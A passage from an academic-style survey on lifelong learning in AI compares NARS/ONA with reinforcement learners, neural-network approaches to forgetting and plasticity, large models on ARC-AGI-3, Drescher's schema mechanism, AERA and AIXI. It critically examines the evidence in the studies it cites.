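NARS keeps changing its beliefs and goals for as long as it runs, but a system can change constantly without improving. Lifelong adaptation also requires the system to learn while it works, keep old skills while it acquires new ones, recover quickly when earlier conditions return, and stay within fixed limits on memory and computing time.

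Suppose a plumber connects a kitchen's hot and cold taps the wrong way round. A household robot should notice that the left tap now runs cold and learn the new arrangement without forgetting how to fill a kettle. When the plumber corrects the mistake a month later, the robot should need little or no practice to return to its old habits. It should still be able to adapt this way after ten years of similar changes.

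The 2025 dissertation *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* distinguishes adaptation from robustness. A robot that always tests the water before running a bath is robust, because the habit works whichever tap is hot, while a robot that learns which tap is now the hot one has adapted.

### Balancing a pole when the controls reverse

*Comparison of Machine Learners on an ABA Experiment Format* (Eberding, Thórisson and colleagues, 2021) tested recovery with the cart-pole task, a standard exercise in reinforcement learning. The program pushes a cart left or right fifty times a second to balance a pole hinged to the cart. An attempt ends when the pole leans more than 12 degrees or the cart moves more than 2.4 metres from the centre. A program passes if it averages at least 195 steps, or about four seconds, over 100 attempts in a row.

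In phase A the controls worked normally. In phase B they were reversed, so the command to push left pushed the cart right. The researchers then restored the normal controls for a second A phase. In the main test, the researchers switched the controls as soon as the program had passed. They published the results as graphs, and the table gives their descriptions of them.

| Learner | How it learns | Reported result after the changes |
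|---|---|---|
| Q-learner | Keeps a table of the reward to expect from each action in each situation | Passed faster after each change |
| Double deep Q-network | Estimates the same values with neural networks | Passed faster after each change |
| Policy-gradient learner | Adjusts its way of choosing actions directly | Retraining took longer than the original training |
| Actor-critic | Adjusts its choices and also estimates their value | Retraining took longer than the original training |
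| ONA | Learns rules about what its actions lead to | Comparable performance in both A phases |

Every learner did far worse immediately after the controls reversed, and most did not regain their original level in phase B. Eberding and colleagues conclude that only NARS performed comparably in the two A phases, which they take as evidence that it had retained what it learned in the first. This is hard to reconcile with their description of the Q-learner and the double deep Q-network, which passed sooner after every change. The two statements may refer to different measures, such as the level of performance and the speed of reaching it, but they don't explain this.

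Comparable performance in the two A phases is also weak evidence of retention, because a program that erased its memory at every change would learn the task from scratch each time and do equally well in both. A program that had retained something should learn faster the second time, and by that standard the evidence of retention is stronger for the Q-learner and the double deep Q-network.

In another version of the test, an extra input indicated the current phase. This helped ONA, the actor-critic and the double deep Q-network. ONA can use this input to form separate rules for normal and reversed controls. Otherwise, revision pools the evidence from both phases. The actor-critic was also tested with phase B lengths from 250 to 1,000 attempts. The longer it practised with reversed controls, the worse it did when the normal ones returned.

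The learners received different information. ONA can't use raw numbers, so the researchers divided each of the four measurements into four ranges by hand, with narrow ranges near the balanced position. The Q-learner had six or twelve equal ranges per measurement. Its ranges for the cart's speed were almost 7 metres per second wide, so in practice they gave it little more than the cart's direction. The other three learners had the exact numbers. ONA also had a third action, applying no force, and ran only five times, while most of the others ran thirty times. Eberding and colleagues point out that dividing up the measurements gives the Q-learner some of its designers' knowledge, but this is equally true of ONA. Hammer, who develops ONA, says the unequal inputs weaken the result.

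### ONA against Q-learning

Q-learning is one of the most basic methods of reinforcement learning. After each action, the program updates one entry in its table:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here Q(s, a) is the expected reward for taking action a in situation s, and r is the reward just received. max Q(s′, a′) is the value of the best action in the new situation s′. The discount γ makes later rewards count for less, and the learning rate α determines how far the entry moves.

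Beikmohammadi and Magnússon (2023), in *Comparing NARS and Reinforcement Learning*, compared Q-learning with ONA on seven tasks. They ran each program ten times per task, for 100,000 steps. They set the Q-learner's α to 0.7 and γ to 0.618. The first time the Q-learner reaches a goal worth one point, the value of the last step therefore rises from 0 to 0.7. On the next visit, the value of the step before that rises to 0.7 × 0.618 × 0.7, or about 0.30.

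| Environment | Task | Better performance |
|---|---|---|
| CliffWalking | Cross a grid without stepping off a cliff | Q-learning |
| Taxi | Collect a passenger and deliver them | Q-learning |
| FrozenLake, 4 × 4 | Cross the ice without falling into a hole | ONA |
| FrozenLake, 4 × 4, slippery | The same, with random slips | ONA |
| FrozenLake, 8 × 8 | The same on a larger grid | ONA |
| FrozenLake, 8 × 8, slippery | The same, with random slips | ONA |
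| FlappyBird | Fly through the gaps between pipes | Q-learning |

On slippery ice, a move goes in the intended direction only a third of the time and otherwise goes to one side. Beikmohammadi and Magnússon conclude that NARS is especially promising for tasks with this kind of randomness. But ONA also did better on non-slippery ice, so randomness did not change the ranking. ONA's four wins were all on versions of one game.

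The Q-learner's settings probably made FrozenLake harder for it. Beikmohammadi and Magnússon chose the combination that did best on average across the tasks. With a learning rate of 0.7, an entry's last two updates determine 91% of its value, which makes it a poor estimate of the average when the same move can have three results. The Q-learner's rate of random actions also fell to about 6% by its 300th attempt, so it may have largely stopped exploring before it had reached the goal often enough to learn the route. Beikmohammadi and Magnússon accept that other settings might have helped, but argue that a general system shouldn't need different settings for each task. ONA used its default rate of random actions throughout, which is an advantage if that rate also works on more varied tasks.

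The two systems again received different inputs. ONA received a signal only when it completed a task, while the Q-learner received every reward and penalty. This made no difference in FrozenLake, where the only reward is for reaching the goal. In CliffWalking, the Q-learner also received a penalty for falling. In FlappyBird, ONA received the two distances to the next gap as a single name, such as "138_-4". For the same position, the Q-learner received 142, the sum of their absolute values, so it couldn't tell whether the bird was above or below the gap. The Q-learner still did better than ONA, perhaps because it could treat many similar positions as one, while ONA treated "138_-4" and "138_-5" as unrelated terms.

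Hammer gave both programs the same inputs in his own comparison, with ten runs of 10,000 steps for each program on each task.

| Task and measure | ONA | Q-learner |
|---|---|---|
| Space Invaders, share of shots that hit | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Pong, share of balls returned | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Pong without the "stop" action | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Grid robot, food collected | 91 | 87 |

The only large gap is in Pong. The bat kept moving until the program chose "stop", so what happened next could depend on an action several steps earlier. Q-learning assumes that the current situation and action are enough to predict what follows, and the Q-learner never learned to use "stop". ONA learned to move the bat until it was level with the ball and then stop, though it failed in three runs. Adding the bat's direction to the input would have supplied the missing information and probably removed much of the gap.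 For the grid robot, Hammer writes that the Q-learner finished slightly ahead, which contradicts his table.

None of these tasks changed while the programs were learning, so the two comparisons mostly measure ordinary learning. Both papers still argue that ONA is better suited to change. Hammer points out that a learning rate that falls with time can't work for a system that has to keep adapting at the same speed. Beikmohammadi and Magnússon say that ONA avoids this problem because the effect of new evidence depends only on how much evidence the belief already has.

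The learning rate still falls, although separately for each belief. After n units of evidence, the next unit moves the frequency 1/(n + 1) of the way towards the new result. Suppose a rule works 50 times, fails 50 times after conditions change, and then works again. The table compares revision, at one unit of evidence per trial, with a program that always moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards the latest result.

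| | Revision | Constant learning rate of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate after 50 successes | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Failures needed to bring it below one half | 51 | 7 |
| Estimate after 50 failures | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| Successes then needed to bring it above one half | 1 | 7 |

Revision makes the return to old conditions easy because it gives up the old rule so slowly. Johansson's reversal experiment had already shown that slowness, though he never switched the task back. Capping confidence would reduce the slowness. With a limit of 0.95, a belief could never hold more than 19 units of evidence, so each new unit would still move it by a twentieth. ONA also has an advantage that the table doesn't show. A rule about something new starts with no evidence, so it can change quickly however long the system has been running.

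Later work has not repeated the cart-pole test on a larger scale. Isaev (2025), in *Non-Axiomatic Reasoning and Causal Explorative System (NARCES)*, reports that NACE learned from considerably less data than most leading reinforcement learners in Minigrid, a set of small grid worlds. NACE uses only some parts of Non-Axiomatic Logic, so this is indirect evidence about NARS. *NS-Gym* (2025) provides standard versions of cart-pole and FrozenLake in which conditions change, and these would suit a new test of ONA with equal inputs.

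### Forgetting and loss of plasticity in neural networks

A neural network stores what it has learned in a shared set of adjustable numbers called weights. The smallest network for the cart-pole task has one weight, which it multiplies by the pole's lean to get the push. If the best weight is 2 with normal controls, it is −2 with reversed ones. Training on the reversed task moves the weight from 2 to −2 and erases the original skill, which is called catastrophic forgetting. A large network has room for both skills, but ordinary training doesn't protect the weights the original skill depends on.

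Loss of plasticity is a gradual decline in a network's ability to learn. *Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning via Dynamical Isometry* (2026) describes several causes. Many networks use units that output zero whenever their total input is negative. If a unit's input becomes negative for every example, the unit gets no further corrections and stays inactive. Weights also tend to grow during training, and in networks where only their direction matters, the same correction then has less effect. A sideways correction of 0.1 turns a set of weights of length 1 by nearly 6 degrees, but a set of length 10 by only about half a degree.

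The two problems are hard to solve together, since protecting old weights leaves less freedom to learn. *SoftModel* (2026) describes a network that adds new weights where learning has stalled and replays old material from its own stored experience. This addresses both problems, but a network that keeps growing will eventually exceed a fixed resource limit. *NeuMoSync* (2026) changes the network's architecture to preserve plasticity and speed up adaptation, with few extra weights. *Preserving Plasticity* instead keeps the network near dynamical isometry, a state in which signals neither grow nor fade much as they pass through the layers. Earlier remedies included resetting little-used units and pulling the weights back towards their starting values.

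Loss of plasticity may also be less severe outside the laboratory. Liu and Mou (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, point out that most tests change the task abruptly. In one, a network memorises random labels for a set of images, and the experimenters then replace all the labels at once. Liu and Mou blended the old labels into the new ones over many small steps. Across four kinds of task, networks kept their ability to learn for longer when the change was gradual. They argue that small changes let the weights follow a good solution as it moves, while a sudden change can leave them stuck in a bad one.

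For tasks that do change suddenly, they suggest training on a mixture of examples from the old and new tasks, gradually increasing the share from the new one. This can work for a developer who has data from both tasks, but a robot whose controls suddenly reverse has only its own past experience to mix in, and it must cope with the reversed controls while it learns.

NARS stores its beliefs separately, so learning about taps doesn't overwrite what it knows about kettles. It still has its own forms of the forgetting and loss of plasticity seen in neural networks, because it deletes low-priority concepts when memory is full and is slow to change well-supported beliefs. These effects are easier to inspect in NARS than in a network's weights, but they aren't necessarily smaller.

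### Function approximation and self-organisation

*Different Conceptions of Learning* (Wang and Li, 2016) describes mainstream machine learning as "using an algorithm to learn an algorithm". The learner tries to find a function, a fixed rule that assigns an output to each input. It generalises from training examples of that function by assuming that similar inputs have similar outputs. Neural networks suit this purpose well. According to Wang's Temple University course, *CIS 5603. Artificial Intelligence*, a three-layer network can approximate any function, though finding the right one isn't easy.

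Wang calls learning in NARS self-organisation. The system has no target function to converge on, and its knowledge changes as a long-term effect of reasoning. *A General Theory of Intelligence* attributes this process to the permanent shortage of knowledge and resources. Wang therefore judges learning by his standard of relative rationality rather than by how close the behaviour comes to a correct answer.

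The cart-pole test illustrates the difference. If the inputs are only the state of the cart and pole, no single function gives the right push in both phases, so a learner that has settled on one must start changing it again. One function can cover both phases if the inputs also show which phase it is, or include enough recent history for the learner to work it out, for example from a push that moved the cart the wrong way.

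Wang's contrast is weakened by the fact that a function that takes the whole history as its input can respond differently after every new experience, even though the function never changes. A real machine can't keep or process an unlimited history, however, so it still has to select what to remember. Wang's objection applies best to systems that learn a fixed response to the current input, which described most machine learning better in 2016 than it does now.

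### The era of experience and the big world

Like Wang, some leading researchers in reinforcement learning now want AI that keeps learning from its own experience. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that AI trained mainly on human data will reach its limits in important fields, and that future agents should learn mostly from their own actions. Such an agent would have one continuous stream of experience instead of short, separate conversations. In one example, a health assistant tracks a person's sleep, activity and diet for months and adjusts its advice as it learns what works.

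Silver and Sutton still want the agent to learn from reward, but from measured consequences, such as heart rate or exam results, rather than from a person's opinion of its answer. A neural network could combine these measurements into a reward that fits the user's goal, and adjust the combination if the user is dissatisfied. In NARS, goals are statements in the same language as beliefs, and what the system learns about an action doesn't depend on its current goal. A robot that has learned that the left tap gives hot water can use this to make tea today and to wash up tomorrow. A Q-learner would have to relearn its values for the new reward. Silver and Sutton avoid much of this relearning by giving the agent a world model, which predicts the effects of its actions and can be used for many goals.

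"Welcome to the Era of Experience" uses AlphaProof as its main evidence. This mathematics program started with about a hundred thousand formal proofs, then generated a hundred million more by working with a proof checker. Its results are impressive evidence for learning from experience, but not for learning over a lifetime, because the rules of proof stayed the same throughout. The paper acknowledges that earlier reinforcement learners did well in simulators with clear rewards but did not progress to open-ended problems in the real world.

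The big world hypothesis holds that the world is always much bigger than the agent, so the agent can't learn one perfect solution and has a reason to keep learning. *The Need for a Big World Simulator* (Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues, 2024) says that a small agent must take in, keep and discard the right information, and that existing tests often use unnatural changes. The hypothesis is close to AIKR, which Wang adopted decades earlier.

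Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) argue in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* that no computer would be big enough to solve the problem, because the agent is itself part of the world. They illustrate this with the Game of Life, an endless grid of cells whose simple local rules can carry out any computation. An agent in this world would occupy a finite number of cells, so there would always be more cells outside it, however large it grew.

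They then define a quantity called interactivity, which is high when an agent's future behaviour is complex but predictable from its past. Their experiments measured how much continued learning reduced an agent's prediction errors compared with a copy that had stopped learning. Ordinary deep networks could not sustain high interactivity. Deep linear networks did better, and improved as they got larger, although they can represent only much simpler functions. The experiments support the concern about plasticity, but the interactivity score rewards an agent for finding new things to learn. An agent that stops learning will therefore score badly, but this doesn't show that a robot must keep learning to make good tea.

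### Adapting without changing the weights

Large models that adapt during a session while their weights stay fixed are the strongest evidence against the need for a design like NARS. Silver and Sutton count this as learning from experience, since their definition allows an agent to adapt by any means. ARC-AGI-3 tests this ability with unfamiliar turn-based games in which the player receives no instructions and has to explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it.

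ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares the model's scores with two harnesses, the software that connects the model to the game. With the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. At the maximum reasoning setting, the model scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 98.6% with the other. At the "high" setting, it scored 54.8% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the other, which was the best score with that harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the same effect in an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which improved when it could retain its reasoning and condense its history.

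GPT-6 Astra also learned from little experience. At the maximum setting with the second harness, it needed fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96% of levels. It wrote notes on the rules of each game in a compact notation of its own, along with positions and unfinished plans. These notes resemble the explicit beliefs of NARS, but without a count of the evidence behind each one. The games are much harder than any task in the cart-pole or Q-learning comparisons, so anyone who wants a system that can learn an unfamiliar task today has good reason to choose a large model.

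The scores don't measure adaptation over months. ARC Prize points out that the games have deterministic rules, fixed goals and a tightly bounded format. The notes last for only one game, so the scores can't be used to judge whether a model would keep a lesson while working on hundreds of other games, or how it would handle a rule that changes one month and changes back the next.

Condensing the history could also lose information over time. Suppose a model condenses its history once a day, and each summary has a 99% chance of keeping a particular detail, such as which tap is hot. After six months, the chance that the detail remains is about 16%. The model could store the detail in a separate file, but it would then have to find the right file among thousands at the right moment. NARS has the same problem selecting among its beliefs. The developer could instead train the lessons into the weights,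 but this risks catastrophic forgetting.

The benchmark also doesn't test whether a model can keep working for months with fixed memory and computing power, and the run that scored 99.9% cost about $19,000. NARS is designed to work within such limits, but its comparisons with reinforcement learning lasted at most 100,000 steps on any one task, too short to show whether it keeps useful knowledge over months.

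## Schema mechanisms and AERA, two other systems that build their own knowledge

Gary Drescher's schema mechanism and AERA (Autocatalytic Endogenous Reflective Architecture) also start with little knowledge and learn from experience. Drescher worked on the schema mechanism at MIT in the 1980s as a model of how infants develop. Thórisson and Eric Nivel designed AERA about thirty years later to control machines.

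### Drescher's simulated infant

Drescher's *Suggestions for Genetic A. I* (1980) proposed a mechanism for the first stage of development in Piaget's theory, when a child learns mainly by sensing and moving. He described a working version in his doctoral thesis, *Made-up minds* (1989). Ramstad (1993), in *A Constructivist Approach to Artificial Intelligence Reexamined*, rebuilt much of the mechanism from Drescher's published descriptions.

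The simulated infant lives on a seven-by-seven grid. It has a body, one hand that can reach nine squares, and a field of vision five squares wide. Its ten actions move the hand or the gaze by one square, or open or close the hand. About 140 items, each on or off, represent what it senses, such as the position of the hand or a touch on one side of it. The mechanism starts with no information about which actions affect which items.

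It learns schemas, each of which joins a context, an action and a result. One schema, in words, is:

something touches the fingers / close the hand / the hand holds something

This is a prediction, not an instruction to close the hand. Each schema also has a reliability, the share of trials in which the result followed.

The mechanism starts with ten empty schemas, one for each action, and extends them using statistics. Suppose the infant closes its hand 1,000 times at random and ends up holding something 30 times, while no other action has this result. The 3% rate is low but much higher than for other actions, so the mechanism creates a schema in which closing the hand leads to holding something. It then compares the schema's success rate when each item is on and when it is off. If 30 of the 40 attempts with something touching the fingers succeeded, and none of the other 960 did, it creates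 a more specific schema with the touch as its context.

Drescher called this method marginal attribution. It greatly reduces the search, since ten actions and 140 items allow 784,000 possible schemas even with only one item in the context and one in the result.

The infant can't see the whole grid at once, and none of its original items represents an object that is out of view. In *A Mechanism for Early Piagetian Learning*, Drescher (1987) stressed that his mechanism could create elements, called synthetic items, that were not just logical combinations of existing ones.

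Suppose a schema predicts that looking at a certain place will bring an object into view. The object moves among four places, so the schema succeeds only about a quarter of the time. But the object stays put for about 200 steps on average, so if the infant has just seen it there, there is about a 78% chance that it won't move in the next 50 steps. When the mechanism finds a schema that is unreliable overall but usually succeeds again after a success, it creates a synthetic item that means "this schema would succeed now". The item turns on when the schema succeeds and stays on for a while after the infant looks away. If no new evidence arrives within the expected time, the item's state becomes unknown.

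This is a simple form of what Piaget called object permanence. But each synthetic item depends on one schema, so an item for one place is still far from the idea of a single object that can be seen, touched and moved.

Drescher's infant learned to grasp objects, to move its hand and gaze from one position to the next, and to shift its gaze to bring an object's details into view. It also connected its senses, learning where it would see its hand after moving it. Ramstad reports that the order of learning closely matched Piaget's account. His own version confirmed Drescher's results over twenty runs and found further schemas, including some that used the body as a visual reference point. He left out most of the machinery for pursuing goals and chose actions at random, so his runs test learning but not planning.

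Drescher used more than 4,000 processors of a Connection Machine, a parallel supercomputer, for about a day. Ramstad says the available memory clearly limited the results. The mechanism keeps statistics for each schema on every item and never deletes a schema. With 5,000 schemas and 140 items, it needs 700,000 sets of statistics. Ten times as many of each would require a hundred times as many sets.

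Ramstad's simplified version took just over two days on a workstation with 16 megabytes of memory. A phone with eight gigabytes has 500 times as much, so the original experiment would be easy to run today. Camera input would still be a problem, because replacing the 140 items with a million on/off pixels would allow 40 trillion schemas of the simplest kind. Johnston describes several later systems with similar three-part schemas, including one that uses synthetic elements to represent hidden properties.

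### How AERA builds and removes models

An AERA system starts from a seed containing its top-level goals and a few models. Nivel and colleagues adopted Wang's AIKR and a non-axiomatic logic, so every model remains open to revision. The system is "autocatalytic" because its parts produce further parts, "endogenous" because its behaviour comes from its own goals and operation, and "reflective" because it records what it does and can learn from those records.

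In AERA, a model links two patterns, A → B. It runs forward from A, so when A occurs, the system predicts B. It also runs backward to plan, so when B is a goal, A becomes a subgoal. If B simply happens, the system can assume that A came before it. Before committing to a subgoal, AERA simulates the consequences and checks whether they would ruin a more valuable goal.

AERA creates models when a goal succeeds unexpectedly or a prediction fails. Suppose AERA has the goal of reaching Reykjavik University and gets there on a yellow bus, which none of its models predicted. It goes through the inputs it stored while pursuing the goal, discards those that existing models can account for, and builds a candidate model from each of the rest. One candidate might link the arrival to the bus, and another to rain that morning. AERA replaces the particular values with variables, so the bus model becomes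 "a bus of colour C, number N and licence plate L goes to the university".

This is far too general. Nivel and colleagues use four buses to show how AERA would narrow it down:

| Bus | Goes to the university? | What AERA adds to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow, 19, SX445 | Yes | Use the model for this exact bus |
| Yellow, 19, KH203 | Yes | Use it for any yellow 19 |
| Yellow, 14, PK238 | No | Don't use it for this exact bus |
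| Yellow, 15, UH714 | No | Don't use it for yellow buses, except the 19 |

Each addition is a small model that controls when the original one may run. If the licence plate does not matter, the conditions about exact buses perform poorly and eventually disappear. The system also stops checking plates. When it next reaches the university without having checked one, the success is again unexpected, and AERA builds a simpler model that includes only the colour and number.

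The reliability of a model with e+ successes in e trials is:

reliability = e+ / (e + 1)

If the city reroutes the 19, the model's reliability falls. When it drops below one threshold, AERA stops acting on the model's predictions but keeps checking them in the background, so the model can recover if the change was a temporary detour. If reliability drops below a second, lower threshold, AERA deletes the model.

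A long record of success would delay this. After 90 successes in 100 trials, a model would need 80 failures in a row for its reliability to fall to one half. AERA reduces the delay by basing the decision on a fixed, smaller amount of evidence. If it treated the record as nine successes in ten, eight failures would be enough. Capping confidence in NARS would have a similar effect.

AERA directs its attention by scheduling jobs. Each match between an input and a model creates a small job, and the system runs the highest-priority jobs first. For a prediction, priority depends on its urgency (how soon its deadline is), how likely it is to come true, and how useful the model is for current goals. Suppose a robot predicts that a pan will boil over within two minutes, with likelihood 0.5, and that a parcel will arrive within nine, with likelihood 0.9. With a typical setting, their urgencies are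 0.8 and 0.1. Multiplying these by the likelihoods gives 0.40 for the pan and 0.09 for the parcel, so if both models are equally useful, the pan comes first. The published formula seems to contain a mistake, because it gives an expired goal the maximum urgency, but according to the text the urgency falls to zero.

Nivel and Thórisson also created Replicode, a programming language for systems that write their own code. According to an abstract in Thórisson's *Selected Publications & Presentations*, existing languages suit human minds, so a machine would need something like human intelligence to program itself in them. Replicode instead supports automatic learning, real-time operation, many parallel processes, and programs that can inspect themselves.

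### Learning to interview by watching people

Nivel and colleagues tested AERA on conversation. Two people talked in a simulated videoconference, where each saw the other as an animated figure across a table of objects. Equipment tracked their heads and arms, and other software recognised their words and analysed their tone of voice. AERA watched and then took over either role.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
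|---|---|---|
| Task | Ask for cubes and spheres to be moved, or move them | Ask or answer questions about recycling |
| Language | A few sentence patterns | 100 words in many sentence forms |
| Observation | About 2.5 minutes, 17 turns | About 20 hours, 8,000 turns |
| Reported errors afterwards | 0 | 0 |

The seed included commands for moving the hand, grabbing, releasing and pointing, and models of what these commands do. It also specified the kinds of input, such as an object's type and colour, a person's role, and speech. One top-level goal was to please the interviewer, which the system treated as achieved when the interviewer said "thank you" or asked a new question. For the second experiment, the researchers added rewards for speaking as the interviewee and for getting the other person to speak as the interviewer, but still supplied no grammar.

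By watching, AERA learned to take turns, put words in the right order, and point while saying "there". It learned to use "it" for the object most important to its current goals. As interviewer, it also learned to keep to a time limit, having seen the human interviewer interrupt when time was running out. When a person later gave unusually long answers early in the interview, AERA predicted that it would miss the deadline and interrupted, although it had never seen that situation.

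The researchers judged success by inspecting videos and by looking for events that recurred in the same order with similar gaps between them. They found similar patterns of asking and answering in conversations with AERA and conversations between humans, though the human patterns were more complex. The pattern analysis is good evidence that AERA learned the rhythm of an interview, but it doesn't measure whether the answers made sense. The evidence that they did is the researchers' own judgment that the videos contained no errors.

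The people in the first experiment were two of AERA's developers, and in the second AERA talked to someone it had already watched. Nivel and colleagues say the results show "without doubt" that it mastered the communication methods. That claim is too strong without new speakers or independent judges. They could also have held back some material for testing, for example by letting AERA hear cans compared with glass bottles and with plastic bottles, then testing it on glass against plastic.

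Nivel and colleagues acknowledge that AERA learned only when something unexpected happened, so it couldn't form hypotheses and test them, and that it had difficulty with hidden causes. They had tried random movements to start learning, but did not allow them in the interview system. That system also didn't use AERA's ability to model and control its own reasoning.

Sheikhlar and Thórisson (2024) have since given AERA a way to propose models by analogy, which they evaluated on a motor-skills task. AERA compares a new situation with familiar ones, reasons backward from its goal to find which similarities matter, and checks the proposed model by acting. Sheikhlar's dissertation, *Autonomous Causal Generalization* (2024), has a 2025 copyright date. As of May 2026, Thórisson's list of selected papers included nothing later than 2024, and the newest entries in OpenAERA's *Publications* were from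 2023. The interview is therefore still the main published evidence that AERA can learn a complex task. In 2026, language models can discuss recycling with far more than 100 words, though they learn from far more language than anyone could hear in 20 hours.

Bieger and Thórisson (2018), in *Requirements for General Intelligence*, propose another kind of evaluation, which compares a system's design with a list of requirements without running the system. They derive the list from air traffic control, where the rules can change daily, and conclude that only some designs for general AI meet the requirements. This method can identify a missing ability but can't show how well a system learns.

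### How the three systems differ

| | Schema mechanism | AERA | NARS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic belief | Context, action and result | Causal model linking two patterns | Statement, such as robin → bird |
| Evidence | Results with and without the action, with more weight on recent trials | Successes and trials | Frequency and confidence |
| Time | Discrete steps | A time interval for every fact | Event times, added in the seventh layer |
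| Built in | Learning method, 10 actions, about 140 items | Learning and scheduling methods, plus a seed | Inference rules and control mechanism, plus inputs and actions for each application |

AERA's reliability equals the product of frequency and confidence in NARS when k = 1. Because it combines the two into one number, a new model with one success in one trial and an old one with 500 successes in 1,000 trials both have a reliability of about 0.50. AERA also stores the counts, so it could distinguish these models as NARS does.

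Drescher's statistics have an advantage over both ONA and AERA. In the earlier dispenser example, ONA kept pressing a useless lever because it never compared pressing with not pressing. The schema mechanism makes this comparison before it creates a schema, so it would find that pressing made no difference. AERA uses the heuristic that an event's cause comes before it, then tests whether the resulting model predicts well, but a model that linked the lever to the food would pass this test every time.

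AERA has the most detailed treatment of time. Its goals and predictions have deadlines, and it can learn simple numerical relationships, such as new position = old position + speed × time. ONA needed people to divide the cart-pole measurements into ranges. In 2013, Nivel and colleagues criticised NARS for adding time only in its seventh layer, which they thought made real-time control difficult. The implementation reached only the sixth layer at that point, but ONA has since shown that NARS can work in real time. Nivel and colleagues also acknowledged that NARS had a richer set of inferences, including analogy and similarity. They expected experiments to compare the two systems, but Thórisson's group later tested ONA on the cart-pole task without including AERA.

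### How much the designers supplied

A critic could object that these systems build less of their knowledge than they appear to, because their designers chose the inputs and the seed. Serov argues that a fixed set of elements for dividing up sensory data already configures an agent and limits what it can learn.

Drescher's infant learned which hand positions were next to each other without being told. The mechanism doesn't use the names or order of its 140 items, so it could learn the same layout if someone shuffled them. But Drescher did decide that the world would consist of squares and that one item would mean "the hand is closed and holding something". Synthetic items extend this vocabulary, though each one depends on a schema made from existing actions and items. An infant with no sense of smell could invent an item for a hidden object, but it couldn't learn what the object smelled like.

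The objection is stronger against AERA's interview. Other software had already turned movement into positions and sound into words, using only the 100 words the researchers allowed. The seed identified objects, colours and roles, and contained models of grabbing and moving. AERA still had to learn how words, gestures and turns fitted together, which is a substantial task.

Nivel and colleagues hold that every system needs a seed. They also defend using ready-made software, which they say is more efficient for well-defined jobs such as speech recognition. In Thórisson's later theory of seed-programmed learning, general learning also depends on the seed, which must refer to things the system can observe from the start. Anything new must overlap with what the system already knows or can infer.

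NARS faces the same objection, and sentences typed in by a person can supply even more knowledge than a seed. The statement robin → bird already contains two human concepts and the relation between them. Johansson likewise gave ONA its symbols and their positions ready-made.

Researchers could measure how much the seed contributes by changing it. They could remove the model of grabbing, or add fifty irrelevant kinds of input, and record how many more hours AERA needed to learn the same interview. They could also give the same seed a very different task, such as sorting laundry. The second interview was a harder version of the first in the same setting, so AERA's success in it provides little evidence of how general the seed is.

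## Comparison with AIXI, the Gödel machine, Soar, ACT-R and Hyperon

NARS, AERA and Drescher's simulated infant all depend on inputs and starting knowledge that their designers chose. AIXI, a mathematical design that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, does without nearly all of this. It starts with no knowledge of its surroundings and assumes only that some computer program could generate them. But it needs unlimited computing power, while AIKR assumes that a system's resources are limited. The Gödel machine is also a mathematical design, while Soar, ACT-R and Hyperon are software.

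### AIXI

AIXI works in cycles. In each cycle it acts, then receives an observation and a reward, and it aims for the largest total reward over its lifetime. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, gives the rule for choosing actions. AIXI follows the policy p, a complete plan for responding to whatever happens, that has the highest value of

Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)) V(p, q)

q is a program that could be generating the agent's surroundings. The sum covers every such program that would have produced exactly what the agent has observed so far, given its actions. ℓ(q) is the length of q in bits, and each extra bit halves the program's weight. V(p, q) is the reward the agent would collect from now on if it followed p and q generated its surroundings.

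Suppose AIXI controls a robot that has to decide whether to check the stove before shutting down for the night, and only two programs fit its experience. In the first, which is 10 bits long, the stove is off, and shutting down without checking earns a reward of 1. In the second, which is 12 bits long, the stove is on, and checking it earns 5. Anything else earns 0. The first program gets four times the weight of the second because it is two bits shorter, so shutting down scores 4 × 1 and checking scores 1 × 5. AIXI therefore checks the stove, although it treats "off" as four times as likely as "on".

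No computer can work out this sum exactly. The only general way to find out what a program produces is to run it, and some programs run forever without producing the next observation. Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can identify all such programs in advance. A computer could keep improving its estimate by running more programs for longer, but it could never calculate how large the remaining error was.

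Hutter's time-limited version of AIXI, AIXItl, considers only policies that a program of at most l bits can carry out in at most t steps per cycle. Each program must output an action and an estimate of the reward that will follow. Before it starts, AIXItl searches all proofs up to a chosen length and keeps the programs that provably never overestimate the reward. In each cycle, it runs these programs and takes the action with the highest estimate.

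This takes about t × 2^l steps per cycle. If l is 100 bits, about thirteen characters of text, there are up to 1.3 × 10^30 programs. A computer running a billion of them per second would need 40 trillion years to make one decision. The proof search at the start usually takes even longer, because a proof about a program is typically much longer than the program.

It is also hard to say in what sense AIXI is the best possible agent. In one of Hutter's examples, the first action leads either to constant reward or to none forever, and the agent has no information about which action does which, so no agent can be sure of doing well. Hutter therefore proved something weaker, that no other policy does at least as well as AIXI in every environment and better in at least one. In 2015, Jan Leike and Hutter showed that when all computable environments are included, every policy has this property, even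 one that never does anything useful. They also showed that AIXI can behave very badly with an unlucky choice of programming language for q, since the language determines which programs are short.

### The Legg–Hutter measure

Legg and Hutter used the same weights to define intelligence. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), the score of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(μ, π)

The sum covers all computable environments μ in which the total reward can't exceed 1. K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment, and V(μ, π) is the agent's expected reward there. An environment with a K of 10 counts 1,024 times as much as one with a K of 20. AIXI has the highest possible score, because Legg and Hutter derived the measure from it.

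IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores very low on the measure, since chess is a single, fairly complex environment. A program that only keeps a table of which actions have earned the most reward after each observation scores higher, because it can earn some reward in many simple environments. The measure counts reward regardless of how the agent obtained it, whereas Wang would look at how fast the agent improves.

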